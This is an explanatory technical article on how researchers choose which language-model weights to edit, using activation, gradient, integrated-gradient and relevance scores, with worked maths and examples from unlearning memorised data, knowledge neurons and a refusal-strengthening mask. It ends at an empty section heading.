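# Choosing which weights of a language model to edit by saliency, and whether the chosen weights cause the behaviour

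## What does it mean to locate and edit the weights behind a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Its knowledge and behaviour depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Weight editing means changing some of those numbers after training to change one fact or behaviour, without retraining the model from scratch. People edit models to correct outdated facts, to remove private or copyrighted text, and to strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

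Editing a model's behaviour starts with choosing which weights to change. Researchers use "localisation" to mean both this step and the resulting claim that certain weights are responsible for the behaviour. A common procedure runs the model on text containing the relevant fact or topic, gives each unit a saliency score based on its activation or gradient, and selects the units with the highest scores. This procedure does not test whether those units cause the behaviour.

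*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024), a paper on removing private data from models, gives the example of a model that has memorised the email address of a made-up person, David Lewis. The model completes the prompt "Contact David Lewis at" with lewis.david@email.com. The task is to stop this completion without changing how the model completes everyone else's address.

### The parts of a transformer

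Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (50,257 entries in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model), and turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. This vector is the initial state at that token's position. The state, also called the hidden state or residual stream, then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each block computes a vector from the state and adds it to the state. The state at any layer is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to that layer (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). After the last layer, the model compares the state with one output vector per vocabulary token and converts the resulting scores into probabilities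 for the next token.

Attention blocks move information between positions. In the example, the model predicts the address at the position of "at", and attention brings information about "David" and "Lewis" there. Feed-forward blocks work on each position separately. They hold about two thirds of the weights, 8d² per layer against 4d² for attention (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*). Much of the work on locating knowledge concentrates on feed-forward blocks.

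A feed-forward layer consists of n hidden units, or neurons. Neuron i has two vectors of weights. Its key, k_i, determines how strongly it responds to the running state x. Its value vector, v_i, is what it adds to the state in return:

m_i = f(x · k_i)

FF(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … + m_n v_n

Here f is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and m_i is the neuron's activation. Some models also add a constant vector, the bias. Llama and many other recent models compute m_i from two key-like vectors instead of one, but the sum has the same form.

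The sum usually has many terms. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, with 4,096 neurons per layer, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single neuron in it. The model may therefore produce David Lewis's address from a combination of neurons, none of which gives it the top score alone.

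In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) write a feed-forward layer's output as a sum over neurons and derive how much each neuron contributes to a token's score. Neuron i, with activation m_i and value vector v_i, adds m_i (e_w · v_i) to the score of token w, where e_w is the token's output vector. This multiplies the token's probability, before normalisation, by exp(m_i (e_w · v_i)). If the activation is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, the factor is e, or about 2.7. The calculation covers only the neuron's direct path to the output and leaves out what later layers do with its contribution.

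### Activations vary, weights stay fixed

The activation m_i changes from prompt to prompt and token to token, but the value vector v_i is a set of weights and stays the same until someone edits it. If an editor sets v_i to zero, the neuron contributes m_i × 0 = 0 whatever its activation. This holds at every position in every input, whether the text is about David Lewis or tax law.

Researchers often silence neurons for a different purpose, to see what changes, which is called ablation. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, list two common forms, replacing an activation with zero and replacing it with its average over a dataset. If the experimenter applies either one on every run, an edit to the weights can produce exactly the same effect. Zeroing the activation is equivalent to zeroing v_i, and fixing it at its average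 is equivalent to zeroing v_i and adding the average times the old v_i to the bias. Han, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models*, state more generally that operations on neurons are equivalent to operations on the weight matrices behind them.

Ablating a neuron on a single prompt can show that the neuron matters for that prompt, but not how much harm silencing it on every prompt would do. The harm can be large because individual neurons frequently respond to several concepts, as Cirillo and colleagues note.

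### Four kinds of edit

The crudest edit is to set the chosen part of the model to zero. *DEPN* (2023) describes an early use of this to stop a model from leaking private data. It scores neurons on sentences that contain private information, picks the neurons that score high in the most sentences, and sets their activations to zero. On BERT-base, a small model by today's standards, this cut the risk of leakage by almost 40% compared with the fine-tuned model, according to the survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023). But erasing more data required editing more neurons, and performance then dropped significantly.

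Scaling multiplies a value vector by a number, which weakens the neuron if it is below one and strengthens it if it is above one. Geva and colleagues reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by raising the weight of only ten value vectors. Han and colleagues scaled neurons in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B to make the text express an emotion such as anger, but the edit made only the emotion word more likely, not its synonyms. This suggests that the neurons carried a pattern of text more than a concept.

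A third option is to compute the change. ROME, a method for rewriting single facts, makes a rank-one change to one layer's matrix of value vectors, and its successor MEMIT distributes such updates over several layers, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises them. "Rank-one" means that all value vectors move along one common direction a, each by its own amount b_i, so that v_i becomes v_i + b_i a. The layer's output then changes by

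(b_1 m_1 + b_2 m_2 + … + b_n m_n) a

The editor chooses a to produce the new answer. The amounts b_i should make the bracket large for the activations that the target prompt produces and close to zero for all others. How selective the edit can be therefore depends on how much the activations for "David Lewis" differ from those for other names. The REVS method has the same structure. For each chosen neuron, it converts the value vector into scores over the vocabulary, lowers the score of one target token and converts the result back. This amounts to shifting every chosen value vector along a single direction that belongs to that token. An address spans several tokens, but Ashuach and colleagues target only the two rarest, because anyone who wants the address needs all of its tokens.

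In masked fine-tuning, a mask selects the weights that the edit may alter, and further training determines the size and direction of the change. Each training step changes a weight θ by −η M ∂L/∂θ, where L is the training loss, η is the step size, and M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Masks can cover whole vectors or individual weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, let 10% of all value vectors change and freeze the rest, while Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, a testbed for methods that remove knowledge, select individual weights. Training with Gradient Difference, a simple loss for removing knowledge, raises the model's error on what it should forget and lowers its error on what it should keep.

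### Forget sets, retain sets and the two demands

Such a loss needs two sets of examples. The forget set pairs prompts with the unwanted answers to remove, and the retain set holds examples whose content the model should keep. Here the forget set contains "Contact David Lewis at" with his address, and the retain set contains the same kind of prompt for other people. Experiments use larger sets. Lee and colleagues use TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, and assign 10% of it to the forget set and 90% to the retain set. Because the people are invented, experimenters can control how often facts about them appear in the training data.

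An edit must change the target behaviour, both on the editor's own prompts and on rewordings of them. It must also be selective, leaving other behaviour as it was. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone, since wiping the model removes David Lewis's address and leaving the model unedited preserves everybody else's.

Ashuach and colleagues measured efficacy and specificity on 205 real email addresses that they found Llama-3-8B had memorised in training. They removed the addresses in batches of 50. In the table below, efficacy reaches 100 when at least one of the two target tokens is no longer among the model's 100 most likely next tokens. Specificity is the percentage of retained addresses that the model still completes exactly. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

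| Edit | Efficacy | Specificity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 62.2 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 53 | 49 | 62.2 |
| MEMIT, adapted for removal | 64 | 25 | 62.2 |
| REVS | 60 | 66 | 61.8 |

The comparison favours REVS, because MEMIT was designed to write facts rather than delete them. MMLU, in the last column, barely changes in any row, even though the MEMIT edit destroyed three quarters of the addresses it should have spared. A retain set of general questions would have missed this damage, so a fair test needs content that resembles the target. Boglioni and colleagues had the same difficulty separating similar content. Some methods removed little when the forget and retain sets held the same type of personal data, so the LACUNA experiments always pair two different types. The David Lewis task is harder because it targets one address among many.

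The two demands also conflict during a single edit. As fine-tuning on the forget set continues, the model tends to lose more of what it should keep, so a comparison at an arbitrary moment can favour either method. One of the measures that Lee and colleagues use therefore compares methods when each model's general utility has fallen to 95% of its starting value.

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the underlying content from its weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) presents a benchmark of hundreds of "concept vectors", which are vectors of weights that encode concrete concepts. Existing removal methods hardly altered these vectors and mostly suppressed their effect when the model ran. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

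### Readable, used, worth editing

Someone who speaks of "the neurons for David Lewis's address" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the neurons' activations show when the text is about David Lewis. The second is that the model uses these neurons, so its answer would change without them. The third, and most practical, is that editing their weights is a good way to change the answer, which also requires the edit to be selective, leaving other behaviour mostly unchanged.

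The feed-forward sum shows how these can differ. A neuron may fire at every mention of David Lewis although its value vector contributes nothing to his email address, either directly or through later layers. Another neuron may promote the beginnings of email addresses after any "Contact … at". The model uses that neuron for David Lewis's address, but zeroing it harms everybody's. An editor can also take a neuron that is active on the prompt and give it a new value vector that makes the address less likely. The edit may well succeed even if the model never relied on that neuron for the address.

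Experiments show that a model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from its activations. The usual tool for reading it is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared ways of ranking neurons and found that the information neurons encode is not the same as the information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke down a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are directions in the running state found by a separately trained network. Ablating 54 features that ranked high both for the probe and for the model's own answer flipped that answer between true and false on 27% of statements. Ablating 54 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features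 flipped 1%. On held-out statements, with 28 features, the first two figures were 12% and 8.5%, so the ordering is better supported than the size of the difference.

Sadeghi and Becker found a related split in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. A good detector avoids directions along which examples of the same class vary widely, because that variation adds noise to its score, but a direction for changing behaviour need not avoid them. Both studies changed the model's activations, not its weights. Their results still matter for choosing weights, because a neuron's high activation on text about a concept is evidence only that the concept can be read from that neuron.

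The weights a model uses for a behaviour can also differ from the weights that can be edited to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues changed stored facts by editing weights outside the places where existing localisation methods had located those facts. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* examines the converse inference, from a successful edit to the location of the behaviour, which is no safer. An edit that removes David Lewis's address shows that changing those weights is enough to remove it, but only making the same edit at other sites can show whether those weights are special.

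## How do activation and gradient scores choose weights?

Large models have too many units for an editor to find the right weights by ablating one unit at a time and watching the answer. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, count 1,376,256 rows in Llama-3.1-8B, where a row is the set of weights that produces one output number of a matrix. Testing each row separately would take over a million runs of the model for every prompt. Saliency scores can replace this search and take much less computation. Activation scores need only ordinary runs on chosen text. Gradient scores also need backward passes, which training uses to compute how the loss changes with each weight, but one backward pass covers all the weights.

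Nearly all the scores in use date from 2024 or earlier, and several began as tools for compressing models or explaining classifiers. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) still compares DEPN (2023) and WAGLE (2024) as ways of locating weights.

### Scores from activations

The simplest score is the average size of a neuron's activation on concept-bearing text:

A_i = average over tokens of |m_i|

To find neurons tied to David Lewis's address, an editor would run "Contact David Lewis at" and some rewordings through the model and select the neurons with the highest average activations. This score measures how strongly a neuron responds to these prompts, but not how it affects the output or responds to other text.

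Some neurons activate strongly on almost any input, so ranking neurons by activation selects them even for unrelated facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, saw this in BERT when they used raw activation as a baseline. They selected about four neurons per fact, and two facts about different relations, such as a country's capital and a person's birthplace, shared an average of 1.92 neurons.

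A neuron with a small activation can still matter if its value vector is long, because what it adds to the running state is m_i v_i. Lee and colleagues therefore use a score that they credit to Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*:

A_i = average over the answer's tokens of |m_i| × ‖v_i‖

Here ‖v_i‖ is the length of the value vector, and the product is the size of the neuron's contribution to the state. The product leaves out the contribution's direction. If v_i is at right angles to a token's output vector, the neuron adds nothing directly to that token's score, however long v_i is.

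Wanda applies the same idea to individual weights. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced it for pruning, which means setting many weights to zero to make a model smaller. Take a matrix W in which the weight W_ij connects input j to output i. The score is

S_ij = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

where X_j lists the values of input j at every token of a sample text, and ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score has an exact meaning. If someone sets W_ij to zero, output i changes by −W_ij x_j at each token, and S_ij is the length of the list of those changes. A weight of 0.01 on an input whose values are around 100 therefore outranks a weight of 0.5 on an input whose values are around 1. Such cases are common in large language models, where a few inputs are consistently far larger than the rest. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing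 a Polish language model, gives this as the reason that Wanda beats a ranking by weight size alone.

Pruning uses general text and removes the weights with the lowest scores. To locate a concept, an editor would instead use text that contains the concept and select the weights with the highest scores. The score then measures how much each weight affects the output of its own matrix on that text, but not what later layers do with that output.

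Eswar and colleagues remove whole rows, so they add up the scores along each row:

s_i = sum over j of |W_ij| × RMS(X_j)

RMS is the root mean square, a kind of average size. This sum is an upper limit on the RMS of the row's output, reached only when all the terms W_ij x_j rise and fall together with the same sign. Usually the terms partly cancel, so a row can have a high score but a small output.

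### Comparing the concept with other text

None of these scores separates neurons that respond to David Lewis from neurons that respond to everything. One remedy is to compare each neuron's activation on the concept-bearing text with its activation on neutral text. *Finding NeMo* (2024) does this for image generators that reproduce training images when they receive certain prompts. The method first measures each neuron's mean activation μ_i and standard deviation σ_i on prompts with no memorised image, and then computes, for a memorised prompt,

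z_i = (a_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where a_i is the neuron's average absolute activation on that prompt. Neurons with a z-score far from zero in either direction become candidates. A neuron whose activation varies widely on ordinary prompts has a large σ_i, so it gets a low z-score even if it is very active on the memorised one. To avoid missing such neurons, the method also adds the k most active neurons in each layer.

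The scores depend on the neutral text. If an editor compares "Contact David Lewis at" with passages on tax law, neurons that respond to any name, any email address or the word "Contact" will score high. If the neutral text is the same prompt with other people's names, those neurons respond about equally to both and mostly score low.

With more than two kinds of text, a score can measure how selectively a neuron responds across all of them. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024), by Tang and colleagues, looks for neurons that serve particular human languages. It runs a model on text in each language k and records the share of tokens on which a neuron's activation is above zero, P_k. Dividing each share by their sum gives numbers P'_k that add up to one, and the score is their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

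LAPE = − sum over k of P'_k log P'_k

Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of three other languages. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives shares of 0.8 for French and 0.067 for each other language, and the entropy of these shares is 0.72. A neuron equally active in all four languages has the maximum entropy, 1.39.

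A neuron that is active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.05% of the others also scores 0.72, although it hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a minimum activation probability. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), they set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities and, of the neurons that pass, keep the 1% with the lowest entropy. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of rule to Llama-3.1-8B, where a neuron had to be active on more than 55.4% of tokens in at least one language. That study warns that the result depends heavily on these thresholds.

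A low entropy also does not show what the neuron responds to. Greek differs from English in script as well as grammar and vocabulary, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses the same score, argues that script matters more in these models. The score uses only whether an activation is above zero, so it does not measure the neuron's value vector or its effect on the output.

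### Scores from gradients

Gradient scores use the gradient of a loss L, computed from the model's output, with respect to each weight. This gradient, ∂L/∂θ_i, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. If L is the forget loss, computed on David Lewis's address, a large gradient means that the model's error on the address changes quickly as the weight changes.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, turn this directly into a mask. SalUn computes the gradient of the forget loss L_f once, at the original weights, and selects every weight whose gradient is large enough in absolute value:

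M_i = 1 if |∂L_f/∂θ_i| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

Fan and colleagues built SalUn for image classifiers and image generators, and set γ to the median, so half of the weights may change. SalUn then fine-tunes those weights on the forget set with wrong labels, while a second loss term preserves performance on the remaining data. The mask stays fixed during fine-tuning, even though the gradients change as the weights change. Fan and colleagues also tried a gradual cut-off instead of a hard one, but it did no better.

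Another weakness of the raw gradient is that it depends on how the weights are scaled in each layer. If a neuron replaces negative inputs with zero, doubling its key k_i and halving its value vector v_i doubles its activation m_i but leaves the product m_i v_i, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged. The gradient with respect to v_i is proportional to m_i, so it also doubles. SalUn could select the weights in v_i in one version of the model and skip them in the other, although both versions compute the same function.

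Multiplying each gradient by its weight removes this dependence, because the weight halves when the gradient doubles. The product also has a natural interpretation. If the loss changed at a constant rate all the way from θ_i to zero, setting the weight to zero would change the loss by

L(θ_i = 0) − L(θ_i) ≈ −θ_i × ∂L/∂θ_i

Multiplying a weight by its gradient estimates the effect of setting that weight to zero. The estimate is first-order, which means it uses only the slope at the weight's current value. The pruning method SNIP ranks weights this way.

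For a neuron, one can add up the products over all the coordinates of its value vector. The sum is exactly equal to the neuron's activation times the gradient with respect to that activation, added up over tokens:

sum over j of v_ij × ∂L/∂v_ij = sum over tokens of m_i × ∂L/∂m_i

Estimating the effect of zeroing the value vector and estimating the effect of zeroing the activation on every token are therefore the same calculation.

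### Squared gradients

An average gradient can hide a weight's importance. If one forget example has a gradient of +1 for some weight and another has −1, the average is zero, and SalUn skips the weight even though both examples depend on it. Fisher information avoids this by squaring before averaging:

F_i = average over examples of (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θ_i)²

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to output y after input x. When the outputs y come from the model's own predictions, F_i measures how sensitive those predictions are to the weight. A small change δ moves the model's distribution over outputs by about ½ F_i δ², on a standard measure of distance between distributions called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In practice, many methods use the outputs in the dataset instead, which gives the "empirical" Fisher information. They also treat each weight separately, which leaves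 out interactions between weights.

The choice between absolute and squared gradients may matter little. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) used each score to build a mask covering half the weights of a small image classifier. The number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either was between 0.83 and 0.94, compared with about 0.33 for two random masks of that size. This close agreement may not hold for a language model, or for masks that select 1% of the weights instead of half.

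### Attribution patching

Setting an activation to zero is a drastic change, and it may not be the comparison an editor wants. Activation patching instead replaces an activation with its value from a different prompt, for instance "Contact Mary Jones at", and measures how the output changes. This takes one run of the model for every unit tested. Attribution patching estimates the result for all units together. In the notation of Cirillo and colleagues, the estimated change in an output measure M, such as the score of the first token of the address, is

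ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

where f(x) is the unit's activation on the original prompt and f(x̃) its activation on the other one. The whole calculation takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. If the replacement value is zero, the formula becomes −m_i × ∂M/∂m_i, which is the estimate of zeroing a neuron again.

Replacing activations with those from a well-matched prompt has the same advantage as choosing good neutral text. If a neuron has the same activation for both names, then f(x̃) − f(x) = 0, so its score is zero whatever its gradient.

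### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, takes one output score and divides it among the units that produced it. It works backwards from the output. Suppose output i of a matrix has already received relevance R_i, and its value is y_i = sum over j of W_ij x_j. In the basic rule, input j gets a share in proportion to its part of that sum:

R_j = sum over i of (W_ij x_j / y_i) × R_i

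The shares of each R_i add up to R_i, so the total stays constant from layer to layer. Practical versions adjust the rule to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, and transformers need extra rules for attention. Eswar and colleagues use a variant called AttnLRP, which needs a single backward-like pass. The resulting numbers divide up the score the model produced. They are not estimates of what would happen if a unit were absent, so only experiments can establish a link between LRP and ablation.

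### Integrated gradients and the effect of zeroing one neuron

First-order estimates are inaccurate when the output does not change at a constant rate. Probabilities often don't, because once the model gives an answer a probability near 1, a small change in any one neuron has little effect on that probability.

Suppose a neuron has activation a = 4 on some prompt, and the probability of the right answer follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(4 − 2a)). Zeroing the neuron lowers this probability from 0.98 to 0.02, a drop of 0.96. But the curve is almost flat at a = 4, with a gradient of 0.035, so activation times gradient gives only 4 × 0.035 = 0.14, about a seventh of the true effect.

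Integrated gradients, a method originally for explaining which inputs matter to a network, corrects this by measuring the slope at many points along the way. Dai and colleagues applied it to neurons in 2021, to find what they called knowledge neurons. Their test cases are sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", where BERT has to fill in "Dublin". Let g(a) be the probability of the correct answer when someone fixes one neuron's activation at a and lets the model compute everything else as usual. If the neuron's actual activation on the prompt is m, its score is

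Attr = m × ∫₀¹ g′(αm) dα

where g′ is the slope of g. As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron goes from zero to its actual value, and the integral averages the slope over that path.

The integral has a simple solution. Substitute a = αm, so that da = m dα. The limits become 0 and m, and

Attr = ∫₀ᵐ g′(a) da = g(m) − g(0)

by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The term g(m) is the probability that the unedited model gives to the answer, and g(0) is its probability with the neuron at zero. The knowledge-neuron score is therefore exactly the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is zeroed on that prompt.

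The only gap between the two is numerical. A computer cannot evaluate the slope at infinitely many points, so Dai and colleagues use 20:

Attr ≈ (m/20) × [g′(m/20) + g′(2m/20) + … + g′(m)]

In the example with the S-shaped curve, this sum gives 0.96, the same as the true drop to two decimal places.

For a single neuron, setting its activation to zero and running the model once therefore gives the same score as the integral, without any gradients. The score is a causal effect, but only on one prompt and one answer, with every other neuron free to respond normally. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a later version that starts from a baseline value instead of zero. By the same argument, its score is the drop in probability when the neuron is returned to that baseline. If the baseline is the neuron's average activation, the score is the effect of mean ablation.

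### Moving many neurons together

The formula moves one neuron at a time, so it takes many gradient evaluations. BERT-base has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in total. With 20 steps per neuron, one prompt takes 737,280 gradient evaluations, and the nine prompts that Dai and colleagues used for a typical fact take 6.6 million. They report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact. GPUs of the time were far too slow to run that many separate evaluations so quickly, so their software probably moved many neurons in each pass.

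When neurons move together, the identity no longer holds for each of them. Their scores still add up to the drop in probability from zeroing the whole group. Two small examples, each with two neurons whose activations are 1, show how the scores divide that drop. In the first, the model needs both neurons, and the probability of the answer is m_1 × m_2. In the second, either neuron is enough, and the probability is m_1 + m_2 − m_1 × m_2.

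| Case | Score of each neuron, moved alone | Score of each neuron, moved together | Drop when both are zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Either enough | 0 | ½ | 1 |

When either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, zeroing one changes nothing, so the one-at-a-time score is zero for both. An editor who relied on that score would conclude that neither neuron matters. The joint score gives each neuron half the credit, but it does the same when both are needed, so it cannot distinguish a neuron whose removal would destroy the answer from one that the other neuron can fully replace.

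The joint calculation has several versions, and papers do not always make clear which one they use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares three. Conductance moves the model's input from a baseline to its actual value and credits each neuron with the part of the resulting change that passes through it. The paper describes conductance as the most principled extension of the original method to internal units, but notes that recent benchmarks do not use it. IG-inputs also moves the input, but it averages the gradient at each neuron along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the neuron's activation. IG-activations treats the neurons as if they were inputs and moves them directly.

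According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, IG-inputs needs a number of passes proportional to the number of steps, Z. IG-activations handles each of the L layers separately, so its number of passes is proportional to Z × L. For BERT-base, which has 12 layers, 20 steps would take on the order of 20 passes per prompt with IG-inputs and 240 with IG-activations.

*Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a study of search models, applies the integral to weights, moving each neuron's weights from zero to their learned values, again in 20 steps.

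### Combining forget and retain gradients

All the gradient scores so far use only the concept-bearing examples, so they cannot exclude weights that also matter for performance on the retain set. WAGLE and MemFlex use gradients from both sets.

*WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first estimates how the forget loss changes when one weight, θ_i, is multiplied by 1 + μ, where μ is a small number. The forget loss is whatever loss the removal method minimises, for example the negative of the ordinary training loss on the forget set. Let g_f and g_r be the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss with respect to θ_i. If nothing else changes, the forget loss changes by about μ × θ_i × g_f, which is again gradient times weight, scaled by μ.

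Jia and colleagues then add the condition that the model must continue to do well on the retain set. After the change to weight i, the weights readjust so that the retain loss is as low as possible. Working out this readjustment exactly requires the curvature of the retain loss in every direction, a matrix with one row and one column for each weight in the model. WAGLE replaces the whole matrix with a single number, γ, the same for every weight. After further simplification, the score is

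S_i = θ_i × g_f − (1/γ) × g_r × g_f

WAGLE ranks the weights by the absolute value of S_i and fine-tunes only those at the top.

The formula is better seen as a heuristic than as the solution to the stated problem. Read literally, the condition lets the weights undo the change completely. If a weight has just been multiplied by 1.01, the readjustment can divide it by 1.01, which returns the retain loss to its minimum and the forget loss to its starting value. With a single nearby minimum, the exact score would therefore be zero for every weight. The formula gives other values because of the approximations made in deriving it.

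The weights the heuristic selects depend heavily on γ. The second term is larger than the first whenever |g_r| is greater than γ × |θ_i|. Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁻⁶ for TOFU and for WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. For a weight of 0.02, the second term is then larger once the retain gradient exceeds 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the ranking is close to a ranking by |g_r × g_f|. The top-ranked weights are those that strongly affect both losses. WAGLE drops the sign, so it does not distinguish weights whose two gradients agree from weights whose gradients conflict. Jia and colleagues set γ to 10⁴ for removing the Harry Potter books and to 10⁶ for reducing toxic text. At these values the second term almost disappears, so the score is close to gradient times weight on the forget set and makes little use of the retain set.

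MemFlex handles the retain set more directly. Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *To Forget or Not?*, take a forget example, replace its answer with a random one, and compute the gradient of the loss on that random answer. They repeat this five times and average the results to get a forget gradient G_f. A similar procedure on the retain set gives G_r. For each part of the model, they then compute the cosine between the two gradients,

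cos(G_f, G_r) = (G_f · G_r) / (‖G_f‖ × ‖G_r‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. MemFlex selects the parts that satisfy two conditions:

cos(G_f, G_r) < μ and ‖G_f‖ > σ

The first condition removes parts where the change that replaces the forget answers would also push the retain answers towards random ones. The second selects parts that would have to change a lot to replace the forget answers. In the David Lewis example, a part of the model that produces email addresses for everybody should have nearly parallel gradients, so MemFlex would not edit it.

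The original MemFlex selects whole modules, and WAGLE selects single weights. To compare them on equal terms, Lee and colleagues rewrote both to score value vectors. Their version of WAGLE averages the signed scores of a vector's weights, so positive and negative scores can cancel. Their version of MemFlex sets μ to 0.95, which excludes only vectors whose two gradients are almost parallel, and sets σ so that about 10% of the vectors remain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these changes may affect how well the methods work.

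### From scores to a mask

A score assigns each unit a number on each prompt, but an editor must decide once per unit whether to edit it. The steps that turn the numbers into that decision can change the selection as much as the choice of score.

Scores from different prompts are usually averaged into one number, but this lets one prompt with extreme values dominate. Dai and colleagues instead find the neurons that score at least 0.2 times the highest score on each prompt, then keep only those that pass on most of the prompts for the same fact. They reason that different wordings of a fact should share the neurons that express it, while neurons for grammar or particular words should vary. *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* uses a similar count, the percentage of examples on which a neuron exceeds 0.1 times the maximum. Counting keeps one extreme prompt from dominating, but it discards neurons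 that matter a great deal for only a few wordings.

Editors also have to decide whether to keep the score's sign. If a score estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron on the right answer, a positive value means that the neuron supports the answer and a negative value means that it works against it. The sign is essential when the edit zeroes the selected neurons, because zeroing one with a negative score makes the answer more likely. In masked fine-tuning, training determines which way each weight moves, so the absolute value is a reasonable choice, and SalUn and WAGLE both use it. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) also takes absolute gradients but keeps only the largest value within each component, so a single coordinate can give a component a high score.

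Gradients and activations can be much larger in some layers than in others, and ranking all units together then selects mostly from those layers. In the image classifier that Habbati and colleagues studied, about 92% of the squared forget gradient was in the final layers. To correct for such differences, Lee and colleagues normalise the activation score within each layer before comparing across layers. Wanda goes further and compares each weight only with the other weights that feed the same output, and *MaZO* (2025) uses the same rule to choose which weights to fine-tune. Ranking within small groups spreads the mask evenly over the model. This suits pruning, where every output needs some weights, but if a behaviour depends mostly on a few layers, the mask still has to include weights from other layers.

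Eswar and colleagues combine several of these choices in a mask for refusal. They want rows whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests, so they look for rows that promote compliance. For each prompt, they compare the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, such as the start of "Unfortunately", with the scores of tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". LRP or integrated gradients then gives every row a signed share of the difference. They keep only the negative shares, which favour compliance, and average their sizes separately over harmful prompts and over matched harmless ones. Within each layer, they convert the averages to percentile ranks. The score of row i is

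S_i = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts − λ × rank on general text

Subtracting the harmless rank filters out rows that promote compliance with any request. The last term, with λ between 0.2 and 0.8, protects rows that are necessary for ordinary language. Percentile ranks put all layers on the same scale but discard the size of the scores, so some row ranks first even in a layer where no row has much to do with compliance.

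The cut-off remains, and methods differ widely in where they put it.

| Method | Unit | Sign of the score | Units compared | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | neuron | kept | all neurons, for each prompt | 0.2 × highest score, then shared by most prompts |
| *Language-Specific Neurons* | neuron | always positive | all sufficiently active neurons | lowest 1% |
| SalUn | weight | dropped | all weights | median |
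| WAGLE | weight | dropped | all weights | tuned for each task |
| MemFlex | module | enters through the cosine | each module against fixed thresholds | two thresholds |
| Refusal mask of Eswar and colleagues | row | only negative shares kept | rows in the same layer, then all rows | top 0.5% to 10%, tuned |

Dai and colleagues end up with about four neurons per fact, or 0.01% of the neurons in BERT-base, while SalUn selects half of all weights. "Finding the weights" for a behaviour can therefore mean very different things.

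Some of these cut-offs also depend on the result of the edit. Jia and colleagues search for the best mask size on each task. Eswar and colleagues try at least 36 combinations of λ and mask size for each attribution run. They keep the combination that produces the most refusals of harmful requests, provided that the model refuses at most 10% of harmless ones and still predicts ordinary text reasonably well. Part of the chosen mask's success comes from this search, so a comparison with random weights is fair only if the random masks go through the same search.

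## Why can a high score and a causal effect come apart?

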